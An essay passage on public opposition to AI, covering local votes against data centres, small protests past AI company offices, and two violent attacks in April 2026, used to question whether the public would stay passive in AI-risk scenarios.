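People have acted more against data centres than against the risk of extinction from AI. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, in 10 states by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news organisation Capital B, so the results don't measure whether voters think AI might kill everyone.

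Local votes against data centres still matter for the passive-public scenarios, because advanced AI needs data centres. A resident who has never heard of loss of control can help slow AI development by voting against a noisy building. The effect may be small, since a company that loses in one town can often build in another. But a scenario writer can't assume that AI will spread unopposed just because few people expect a catastrophe.

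Street protests have been much smaller. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a march of up to 500 people, by the organisers' count, past the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in early 2026, and another of 200 people against data centres in Virginia. Small numbers can still have an effect. OpenAI reportedly went back to negotiate further safeguards after a public outcry over its contract with the Pentagon.

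There were also two violent attacks in April 2026. Someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Nobody was hurt. Like the crowd that burned down the radio station in Quito, the attackers seem to have targeted people they blamed, which makes this political violence rather than panic. Two attacks are almost no evidence of how millions of people would behave, but they are a reason to doubt that everyone would stay passive if AI took their jobs.
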